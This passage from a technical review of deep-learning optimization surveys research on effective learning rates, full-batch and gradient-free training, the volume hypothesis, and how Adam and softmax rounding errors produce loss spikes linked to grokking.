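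Very different schedules can produce nearly the same loss at every step if the effective learning rate follows the same curve. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, define this as the learning rate divided by the size of the weight matrix it acts on. If the learning rate stays at 0.001 while the size grows from 10 to 20, the effective rate falls by half. They trained models with learning rates that rose, fell or oscillated, and rescaled the weights at each step to keep the effective rate on the same curve. Across 26 comparisons, using AdamW, Muon and Signum on models with up to a billion weights, the median difference in loss was 0.0025. Changing only the random seed in one of these setups made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016. The match was about eight times worse when they removed one kind of normalization from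 the attention layers and froze the scaling factors of another, and they do not know why.

Weight decay acts largely through the effective learning rate. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate of a run without weight decay to match the effective rate of a run with it, the two losses stayed within 0.005 of each other. This also explains why a run with weight decay often has a higher loss at first and a lower one at the end. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, which makes the effective steps larger, and as with the image networks, the benefit of larger steps appears late.

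All this concerns the loss, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the models also made the same predictions.

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), Dremov, Hägele and colleagues started from one model with 210 million weights and varied only the last 20% of training, when the learning rate decays. For each shape of decay, they trained nine models on the same text, each in a different order. If the rate stayed high for longer, the nine models ended further apart, but averaging their weights gave a better model. If the rate dropped at once, the models were more alike and had made less progress. The best shapes were in between. In one of them, the rate was proportional to 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay completed, so it dropped quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In *WSM* (2025), the same shape gave the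 best benchmark scores when a much larger training run, already 7 trillion tokens long, continued for another 100 billion.

The decay also affected which training text the model predicted best. Before the decay, the model did best on the batches it had seen most recently. Afterwards this pattern was different, because the last batches arrive when the rate is almost zero and barely change the model. In this respect the schedule changes the learned function, but only in how strongly the model remembers particular stretches of its data.

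To look for changes inside the network, Dremov and colleagues also trained a simple linear readout on each layer every 1,000 steps to predict the next word. The predictions improved in all layers during the decay, most of all in the last ones, but they write that these experiments did not lead to useful conclusions about which internal mechanisms change. How warm-up changes these mechanisms is no better understood. According to earlier work they cite, warm-up stabilizes early training and lets the model tolerate a higher peak rate, so it may influence what a model learns mainly by making that higher rate possible.

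## Training without gradient noise, and without gradients

Several effects in the earlier sections involve randomness. Small batches can remove Adam's preference for the ℓ∞ margin, and in Li and colleagues' experiments artificial noise provided most of the benefit of a large learning rate. Many researchers have therefore believed that networks generalize well because SGD computes each gradient on a random batch. If so, training without this randomness should lower test accuracy.

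### Full batches on CIFAR-10

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient on all 50,000 training images. Their reference run used SGD with momentum, batches of 128 and randomly flipped and cropped images. With the same settings but full batches, accuracy on held-out images fell by 20 points. They then changed the recipe in stages:

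| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batches, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run failed partly because it was too short. SGD takes 390 steps per pass over the data, but full-batch GD takes only one, and after 300 steps the network was still far from fitting the training images. The longer run raised the learning rate to 0.4 over 400 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve to about 0.1.

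Clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length without changing its direction. Full-batch training runs close to the edge of stability, where the loss can suddenly spike, and clipping limits how far a single step can move the weights. With clipping, the full-batch run reached the same training loss as SGD, but its error on held-out images was about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD, so the two networks computed different functions.

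The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. At a learning rate of 0.4, it raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the rate to 0.8 raised accuracy further to 95.54% with the penalty, but did not help without it. Clipping was still necessary, since a single run with the penalty but no clipping reached only 91.08%.

Nearly the same settings worked for four other image networks. For a ResNet-50, full-batch accuracy rose from 55.03% to 96.06%, slightly above SGD's 95.65%.

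### Is the penalty SGD's bias in another form?

The penalty comes from an analysis of what SGD does on average. GD takes steps of finite length, so it does not follow the smooth downhill path of the loss L exactly. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020 that it stays closer to the smooth path of a slightly different loss:

```
L + (η/4) ‖g‖²
```

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. For the one-weight loss ½ a x² with ηa = 0.5, each GD step multiplies x by 0.5. Over the same time, smooth descent on L multiplies x by 0.61, and smooth descent on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.54.

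For SGD, the squared length of the full gradient gives way to the average over all batches:

```
L + (η/4) × average over batches B of ‖g_B‖²
```

Suppose two batches have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch GD doesn't change the weight. But the average squared batch gradient is 9, and SGD is biased toward weight values where this average is small.

Geiping and colleagues added this second term to the loss as a penalty and computed it on blocks of images that stayed fixed throughout training, which restored SGD's bias without its randomness. In a brief search, the penalty strength predicted by the theory worked best. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD changed its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs and fits the idea that SGD already has this bias.

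The experiment shows that gradient noise is not necessary for good accuracy on this task, but it does not show that the optimizer's bias is unnecessary. Full-batch GD with clipping but no penalty tests that better. It came within 2 points of SGD's accuracy, though GD at a learning rate of 0.4 has its own biases.

Adding simple random noise to the full gradient did not substitute for mini-batches. In the 300-step setting, noise of a fixed size lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and noise proportional to the gradient raised it only to 79.25%. Geiping and colleagues cite other studies in which noise that was stronger in some directions than in others did improve large-batch training.

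Randomly flipping and cropping the images still introduced randomness, so Geiping and colleagues made ten random versions of every training image in advance and trained on this fixed, tenfold larger set. Full-batch GD then reached 95.11% in a single run, with no randomness after the weights were initialized, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Without clipping and the penalty, full-batch GD reached 88.44%. On the original images alone, it reached 89.17%, better than SGD with its standard settings (84.32%) but slightly worse than SGD with twice the learning rate (90.07%).

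These runs need ten times as many passes over the data as SGD, so they take much more compute. They show that the accuracy matches SGD's, but not that the networks make the same predictions.

### Guess and Check

Full-batch GD still follows the gradient. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried training methods that use no gradients. The simplest, Guess and Check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. It accepts the first network that does so, whichever it is, so any tendency to generalize must come from the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

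Guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets. A function that assigns two labels by coin flips fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on between 2 and 32 examples from two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Such a network can classify its training examples perfectly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, but Guess and Check rarely produced such bad solutions. Its networks were much better than linear classifiers and, at similar training loss, about as accurate as networks trained with SGD.

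Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, that good solutions fill far more of the weight space than bad ones. On larger training sets they used two gradient-free searches, one that changes a single weight at a time and one that tries random neighbours of the best network so far. Accuracy was again similar to SGD's. They point out that these searches do not test the hypothesis directly, since a search that moves step by step may have its own bias.

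The Bayesian-sampling argument by Mingard and Valle-Pérez amounts to a closely related claim, that SGD learns each function about as often as Guess and Check would. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the argument's estimates rely on an infinite-width approximation and so do not carry over to practical networks.

### A handicapped SGD

Peleg and Hein also repeated the comparison itself. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and did the same with Guess and Check:

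| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard (Kaiming) scale | 96.3% |

The original comparison started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are far larger than usual. Large weights produce large scores, so as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss and gradients are almost zero and SGD practically stops. Kaiming initialization, the usual choice, avoids this by scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer. Guess and Check does not benefit from Kaiming initialization, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number leaves its predicted classes unchanged.

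A second criticism is that comparing only networks with equal training loss removes part of the effect in question. Chiang and colleagues first divided each layer's weights by their overall size, since larger weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any answer. A low loss after this normalization roughly corresponds to a large margin, and enlarging the margin is one way gradient training can help. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better if networks were not separated by loss, because most guessed networks have a high normalized loss. The result also depends on the normalization. When Peleg and Hein instead divided the network's output by its steepest slope with respect to the input, wider guessed networks were less accurate than narrower ones at the same loss, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues had found.

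For this reason, Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on plain average accuracy. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and SGD improved almost all of them. At least for these tiny training sets, the well-generalizing networks that SGD finds occupy only a small part of the region of weight space where networks fit the data.

They varied the size of the network to separate the effects of the optimizer from those of the architecture. In wider networks, SGD became more accurate and Guess and Check stayed about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. In deeper networks, Guess and Check became less accurate, and SGD became less accurate or stayed about the same. They attribute this to the architecture, and say deeper networks may well do better with more data.

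### Why random networks can generalize at all

Guess and Check can work when the true rule is easy for the network to represent. Suppose a random draw computes the true rule with probability p. Guess and Check then stops after about 1/p tries at the latest, because the true rule always fits the training examples. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random training examples with probability about e^(−εn), so such a network is unlikely to be accepted within 1/p tries if εn is well above log(1/p). If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, the chance of accepting a network with an error of 2% or more is below 1%.

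The result then depends on how large p is. Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that p can be large enough when a small network can represent the rule, because a huge number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function as the small one. If the connections out of all unneeded units are zero, the connections into those units can have any value. When each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, the incoming weights of a single unneeded unit with ten incoming connections can be set in 59,049 ways without changing the function.

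This count works only for weights from a finite list. With continuous weights, the chance that a connection is exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this by letting every weight vary within a small interval, narrow enough that the output changes by less than a fixed tolerance. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, they prove that a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about

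```
w d W D / n
```

apart from logarithms and constant factors. The error rate here is the share of new inputs on which the output is off by more than the tolerance. For a small network with w = 5 and d = 3 inside a large one with W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 150,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. So the guarantee depends much less on the size of the large network than a count of its weights would suggest.

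Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong, and the random network must fit those too. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound for deep networks is about W times that share, where W is the width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. These bounds explain why guessing can work, but they don't show whether SGD does better, because none of them compares random networks with networks trained by gradients.

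### A proof that guessing can fail

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that neural networks do need gradient descent to generalize in some cases. They studied matrix sensing, with a model that multiplies several weight matrices.

For example, suppose a hidden 2-by-2 matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the experimenter reveals every entry except the 6. If the model is a product of one column and one row, the missing entry must be 2 · 3 / 1 = 6, so every guess that fits is correct. In a model of width k, each entry is a sum of k random products. As k grows, the four entries become more like independent draws from a bell curve, in which case the three known entries don't help predict the fourth. Guess and Check then fits the known entries but fills in the fourth at random.

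As the width k grows, the probability that a guessed solution generalizes approaches the probability for a random network that never saw the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks like 1/√k. The theorem covers linear models and antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. Gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this problem because it grows one strong direction at a time, which favors low-rank solutions. For two-layer linear models, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix at any width, under suitable conditions on the measurements and the size of the starting weights.

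Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix in a product stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound with depth. If each layer doubled the ratio between the two largest singular values, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand. Deep random products are therefore close to rank 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that when the hidden matrix has exactly rank 1, the probability that Guess and Check fails to recover it shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. But this is the most favourable case for guessing, because the hidden matrix has the form that deep random products tend to have.

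The experiments, with 5-by-5 matrices of rank 1 and 15 measurements, agree with both theorems. Guessing improved with depth, up to ten layers, but got worse with width until it was no better than chance. GD did well throughout, except that it was less accurate with a leaky ReLU, an activation the theory doesn't cover.

The width theorem and Madhow and Wang's bound are compatible. Alexander and colleagues keep the data fixed while the width grows, and Madhow and Wang's bound also becomes useless as W grows with n fixed.

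### Counting networks by their test accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. On four tasks, the networks that fill most of the space at low training loss generally did as well as or better than those trained with SGD, which seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

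Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, propose that the amount of data explains the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had at most 32 examples. To test sizes in between, they counted networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. The smallest of these has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, far too many to check one by one. They used the Wang–Landau method, which estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

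1. Start with any network and assume that all combinations are equally common.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change if the new combination is rarer than the current one, according to the estimates so far. If it is more common, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two estimates.
4. Raise the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a fixed factor.
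5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, make the factor smaller and repeat, until it is almost 1.

The rule in step 3 lets the walk reach rare networks that random guessing would practically never find. Suppose 1,000 settings have a test accuracy of 70% and 10 have 90%. With correct estimates, the walk accepts every proposed move from the first group to the second but only one in a hundred proposed moves back, so it spends equal time in both. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that combination too often, and step 4 corrects the estimate.

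Among the networks that fit all training examples, the most common test accuracy is what Guess and Check would almost certainly deliver, because the counts fall off steeply on both sides. Pakman and colleagues compared it with gradient training on 30, 300 and 600 examples from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. The largest estimate took 645 hours. The table shows by how many percentage points gradient training was ahead, first with full batches and then with small ones:

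| Data | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST | deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST | wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

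Every gap shrinks between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, eight of the twelve gaps shrink further and four grow. Gradient training is still 5 to 14 points ahead at 600 examples, so the data are evidence that its advantage shrinks with more examples, but not that it disappears.

The gap also shrinks partly because all the networks improve with more data. For the base network on MNIST, going from 30 to 600 examples raised the random networks' accuracy from 28.5% to 75.0% and that of full-batch training from 58.7% to 88.5%. The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative advantage of gradient training grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

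The number of examples per weight may matter as well as the number of examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the width of the network also mattered, and in one task the advantage of typical networks disappeared when the network was wide enough.

The studies do not agree on how the size of the network affects random solutions:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | better, at equal normalized loss | not reported |
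| Peleg and Hein | about the same | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | better | mixed |

Pakman and colleagues suspect that such differences come from the particular networks and datasets. They also stress that networks with at most about 152,000 binary weights are very different from modern models with continuous weights.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about the choice between optimizers, because both the full-batch and the small-batch runs used Adam. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a technique that updates continuous weights but puts only their signs in the network. The experiment therefore compares Adam with random sampling, not with SGD. The comparisons by Peleg and Hein and by Yang and colleagues used SGD but not Adam. The only part of the optimizer that Pakman and colleagues varied was the batch size. Full batches gave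 higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 cases, but often by less than the variation between runs.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation of generalization. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the true rule as well as the training data, while the volume of weights that produce a function depends only on the architecture. If the true rule changed but still gave the same answers on the training examples, the same networks would fit the data and occupy the same volume, but some that had generalized no longer would. They prefer to say that architectures give simple functions more volume, and that typical solutions generalize when the true rule is simple in the same sense.

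## Slingshots: how Adam and rounding errors can trigger late generalization

Guess and Check stops at the first network that fits the training examples. Gradient training can continue past that point, and on some tasks the network begins to generalize only long afterwards. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delay its name in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97. Modular division undoes modular multiplication, so 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97. The division table has 9,312 entries. The network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn what "49" means only from the equations that contain it.

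Trained on half of the table, the network answered almost every training problem correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance, about 1%, for 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after almost a million. The loss on the held-out half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which practitioners usually take as a sign to stop training.

The length of the delay depends on the amount of data. On another table, when the training share was 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With much larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose together. Weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training recipe. The learning rate had to stay within a range of about a factor of ten. But the million-step run used Adam without weight decay, so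 something other than weight decay must have changed a network that already fitted its data.

### A cycle in the last layer

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated the division experiment with a two-layer transformer of about 450,000 weights. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, and its held-out accuracy started to rise after step 100,000. In between, the size of the last layer's weights went through a repeating cycle:

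1. The last layer's weights grow quickly while the training loss stays near zero. The features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one, hardly change.
2. The training loss spikes, and the network gets training examples wrong that it had already fitted.
3. The last layer stops growing, the features change quickly, and the loss fluctuates until the network fits the data again.

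Held-out accuracy usually jumped around the time of the spike. Thilak and colleagues named this cycle a slingshot. Without weight decay, they saw grokking almost only at the start of a slingshot. In one set of runs, slingshots and grokking both appeared on all 18 arithmetic datasets.

Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, in transformers, image networks and even deep linear networks. They did not appear with AdaGrad or with SGD, with or without momentum. On the division task, SGD with momentum produced neither slingshots nor generalization at any of three learning rates, although each run lasted 1.5 million steps, three times as long as Adam's. Slingshots occurred even with both of Adam's running averages switched off, which suggests that dividing by gradient size is the important factor.

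### The curvature explanation

Thilak and colleagues then varied epsilon. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps.

They suspected the curvature of the loss. On the one-weight loss ½ a x², a simplified Adam without running averages takes the step

```
x ← x − η a x / (|a x| + ε) = (1 − η a / (|a x| + ε)) x
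```

Close to the minimum, |a x| is negligible next to ε, and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa/ε. The weight can therefore settle only if the curvature a is below 2ε/η, whereas GD needs a below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.001, the limits are:

| Method | Largest curvature at which the weight settles |
|---|---|
| GD | 2,000 |
| Simplified Adam, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| Simplified Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.00002 |

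On this account, the last layer grows until the curvature exceeds the small limit, and the optimizer then abruptly moves the weights to another region. Consistent with this, the curvature along the update direction peaked whenever the growth leveled off. Thilak and colleagues presented this account as a hypothesis and wrote that they lacked a satisfactory theory.

The epsilon experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a large epsilon slows all late learning. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves a weight by 0.0005 per step when epsilon is 10⁻⁸, but only by 0.000001 when it is 10⁻⁵. The network may fail to generalize because its weights have almost stopped changing, whether or not slingshots would have helped.

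### When the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero

Later work found the cause in the arithmetic of the loss. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

```
p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)
```

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the score of class k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. These gradients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. In exact arithmetic, the correct class's probability never reaches 1, so every example has at least a small gradient.

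Training software usually computes the loss with 32-bit numbers. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding less than half of that to 1 gives exactly 1. The software subtracts the largest score from all scores before it adds up their exponentials. If the correct class has the largest score, it therefore contributes e⁰ = 1, and the wrong classes contribute tiny amounts. Once the correct score leads by a little over 16, rounding removes those amounts from the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the correct class's gradient are exactly 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

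The gradients of the wrong classes survive, because the software never adds them to 1 and 32-bit numbers are much finer near zero. With three classes and scores of 18, 0 and 0, the gradients are:

| Class | Score | Exact gradient | 32-bit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 18 | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| wrong | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| wrong | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum | | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

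Prieto and colleagues showed that the missing gradient can stop a network from generalizing. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and varied only the precision of the softmax. Networks that began to generalize stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened earliest with 16-bit numbers and latest with 64-bit ones. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any generalization, even with 64-bit numbers. They also took a network that was generalizing and cut off the gradients of the correct classes by hand after 6,000 passes over the data, and it stopped improving.

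Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores prevents the collapse. With this change, the same networks grokked with 40% of the pairs and no weight decay, although their weights kept growing.

Collapse stopped learning in these experiments, yet in the slingshot runs learning resumed late in training. Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots might be a way out of collapse, but left open whether collapse also causes them.

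### From a rounding error to a loss spike

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) answered that question in *Grokking or Glitching?* by following the gradients that remain nonzero. In the last layer, each class has a row of weights, and its score is that row multiplied by the features. Each training example moves every row along the example's feature vector, by an amount proportional to the gradient of the loss with respect to that row's score. As long as these gradients add up to zero, the movements cancel and the average row does not move. After collapse, the wrong classes' rows still move away from the features, but the correct class's row no longer moves toward them. The average row therefore drifts opposite to the average feature vector.

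The drift then feeds back. The surviving gradients push the features away from the average row, which is the direction in which the features already point on average. If W̄ is the average row, h̄ the average feature vector, K the number of classes and r the total probability left on wrong classes, one step of GD gives

```
W̄ ← W̄ − (η r / K) h̄
h̄ ← h̄ − η r W̄
```

The two vectors turn until they point in opposite directions, and then both grow by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step. This growth is exponential, whereas with exact GD on separable data the weights grow only logarithmically. The derivation assumes balanced classes, tightly clustered features, an almost constant r and features that can move freely.

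At first, the growth hardly affects the loss, because the average row adds the same amount to all of an example's scores, which leaves every probability unchanged. The last layer can therefore grow rapidly while the loss stays at zero.

The formula may also explain why slingshots need a method like Adam. With 97 classes and r = 10⁻⁷, GD at a learning rate of 0.001 would need about 10¹¹ steps to grow the two vectors by a factor of e. Adam divides its updates by a term that shrinks with the gradients, so its effective learning rate can reach η/ε = 0.001/0.00000001 = 100,000. At that rate, the same growth takes about 1,000 steps.

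The growth ends in a spike because it is uneven. Examples with more probability left on wrong classes move faster along the common direction, so the examples of a class spread out. Eventually some example's correct score leads by less than the rounding limit, and its gradient jumps from zero to about 10⁻⁷. Adam's denominator still reflects the much smaller gradients before the jump. Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, with a typical earlier gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹:

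```
m  = 0.9 × 3×10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19×10⁻⁷               ≈ 1.5×10⁻⁸
√v = √(0.95 × (3×10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19×10⁻⁷)²)    ≈ 2.7×10⁻⁸
step = 0.001 × 1.5×10⁻⁸ / (2.7×10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)       ≈ 4×10⁻⁴
```

The measured steps match this estimate. Just before a spike, the last layer's weights moved by about 10⁻⁵ per step, and at the spike most moved up or down by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. A step of that size is normal for Adam early in training, but here a large share of the weights takes it at once, in response to a tiny gradient. The predictions become almost random. The large gradients that follow increase Adam's denominator, the steps shrink, and the network fits the data again.

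### Testing the rounding explanation

Liu and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Computing only the loss in 64 bits, while keeping the network's weights in 32 bits, removed the spikes. Subtracting the mean from each example's score gradients, which makes them add up to zero again, also removed them.

They also switched from Adam to plain GD as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero, with a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's magnification. The loss spiked at about the same time as it would have with Adam, but it never recovered. An enormous effective step size is therefore enough to cause the spike, while Adam's changing denominator lets training recover and repeat the cycle.

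Liu and colleagues also argue that curvature cannot be the cause, because under cross-entropy the curvature of the loss falls toward zero as the network becomes certain. This doesn't settle the question for Adam, because its stability limit applies to the curvature after division by the denominators, which shrink at the same time. Stronger evidence comes from training a narrow network at two levels of precision. In 32 bits, the loss spiked both early and late in training. In 64 bits, the late spikes disappeared but the early ones remained, as one would expect at the edge of stability. The curvature peaks that Thilak and colleagues measured are therefore probably a by-product of the spikes, since the curvature returns when the network becomes uncertain again.

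Slingshots also depend on the architecture, learning rate and batch size. On CIFAR-10, they occurred in all 20 runs with a fully connected network, two versions of VGG and a vision transformer, but not with a ResNet-18, where r fell too quickly for the feedback to build up. Smaller learning rates made them more likely. Small batches usually suppress them, because some examples then always keep a nonzero gradient. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG with batches of 256 for a million steps, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero and the features grew rapidly, but there was no spike.

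### Do the spikes cause the generalization?

In modular division, each spike still comes with a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps in Liu and colleagues' run. They interpret the spikes as accidental perturbations that move the network out of a region where it has stopped learning. The fact that the spikes and the accuracy gains occur together does not establish that grokking needs the spikes.

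Thilak and colleagues found that weight decay gave comparable accuracy on the division task much sooner, without a clear slingshot. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a more direct test on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs for training and running five optimizers with three seeds each. All 15 runs with weight decay grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. None of the runs without it grokked, and their test accuracy never exceeded 27%, although some of them had the largest spikes in the study. Among the runs that grokked, those with larger spikes beforehand tended to take longer, but this correlation is weak and arises partly because a longer wait gives more time for a large spike to occur.

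Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the rounding error and compared runs with and without it. If m is the correct class's lead over all other classes combined, the gradient of its score has two equivalent forms:

```
1 / (1 + e^(−m)) − 1   =   −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))
```

Standard software computes the left side, where a tiny e^(−m) disappears when the software adds it to 1. The right side keeps e^(−m) in the numerator, where it survives. With this change, the spikes disappeared, and the networks did better without them:

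| Task and network | Weight decay | Test accuracy with standard loss | With corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b mod 31, transformer | 1 | 94 ± 5% | 100% |
| a² + b² mod 97, fully connected | none | 61%, then 23% after a spike | 85% |

On the first task, the spikes slowed grokking on all five seeds. On the second, the two versions improved together until about step 1,250, when the correct scores reached the rounding limit. A single spike then erased most of what the standard version had learned. On a third task, a³ + b mod 97, a spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%. The second and third tasks used an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶, which allows far greater magnification than the default.

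Barron and colleagues conclude that the effect of a spike depends on what else controls the size of the weights. If weight decay does, spikes only disturb training, but if nothing does, one spike can ruin the solution. They expect spikes to help when there is no weight decay but layer normalization rescales the features just before the last layer. Growing weights then act like a decaying learning rate, as in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' ResNet-18. Each spike enlarges the weights below the normalization, which has the same effect as an unplanned cut in the learning rate.

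This explanation covers the transformers in which Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots help, but it is probably incomplete, because Liu and colleagues turned off layer normalization in their main modular-division experiments and still saw accuracy rise with each spike.

In this account, when weight decay is on, the correct class's lead stops growing at about log(1/ε), where Adam's shrinking steps balance the decay. For the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, that is 18.4, just above the 32-bit rounding limit of 16.6, so the lead reaches the limit before it settles. An epsilon of 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, and training settles without spikes. Without weight decay, the lead keeps growing past log(1/ε), so such a small increase in epsilon does not prevent slingshots.

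A remedy has to restore the correct class's missing gradient as well as remove the spikes. Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the mean removes the spikes but restores only a small part of that gradient. In Barron and colleagues' addition task, it reached 97.9% with the default epsilon but only 48.9% with an epsilon of 10⁻¹², compared with 99.6% for the corrected loss.

### What remains of Adam's implicit bias

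Thilak and colleagues described slingshots as an implicit bias of adaptive optimizers. The rounding experiments contradict the simple form of that description, because Adam with the same settings produces no slingshots when the loss is computed accurately. A slingshot needs both Adam's magnification and rounding error in the loss computation, and whether it improves the solution depends on weight decay, normalization and epsilon.

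Adam also promotes late learning in a more general way, without spikes. Once a network fits its data, the gradients shrink exponentially as the scores grow, and GD almost stops. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that GD would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, which keeps its steps large until epsilon dominates the divisor. That is how the corrected run on a² + b² could reach 85% without spikes or weight decay.

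SGD can do something similar with the right schedule. Prieto and colleagues divided SGD's learning rate by the length of the gradient at every step, and the network behaved much as it did with AdamW, generalizing until softmax collapse stopped it. They also removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, since that part mostly makes the network more confident without changing its answers. SGD then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with almost no delay between fitting and generalizing. The long delay in these tasks therefore results largely from the steps the optimizer takes after fitting the data, and plain SGD fails to grok more because of the size and direction of its steps than because it lacks Adam's per-weight scaling.

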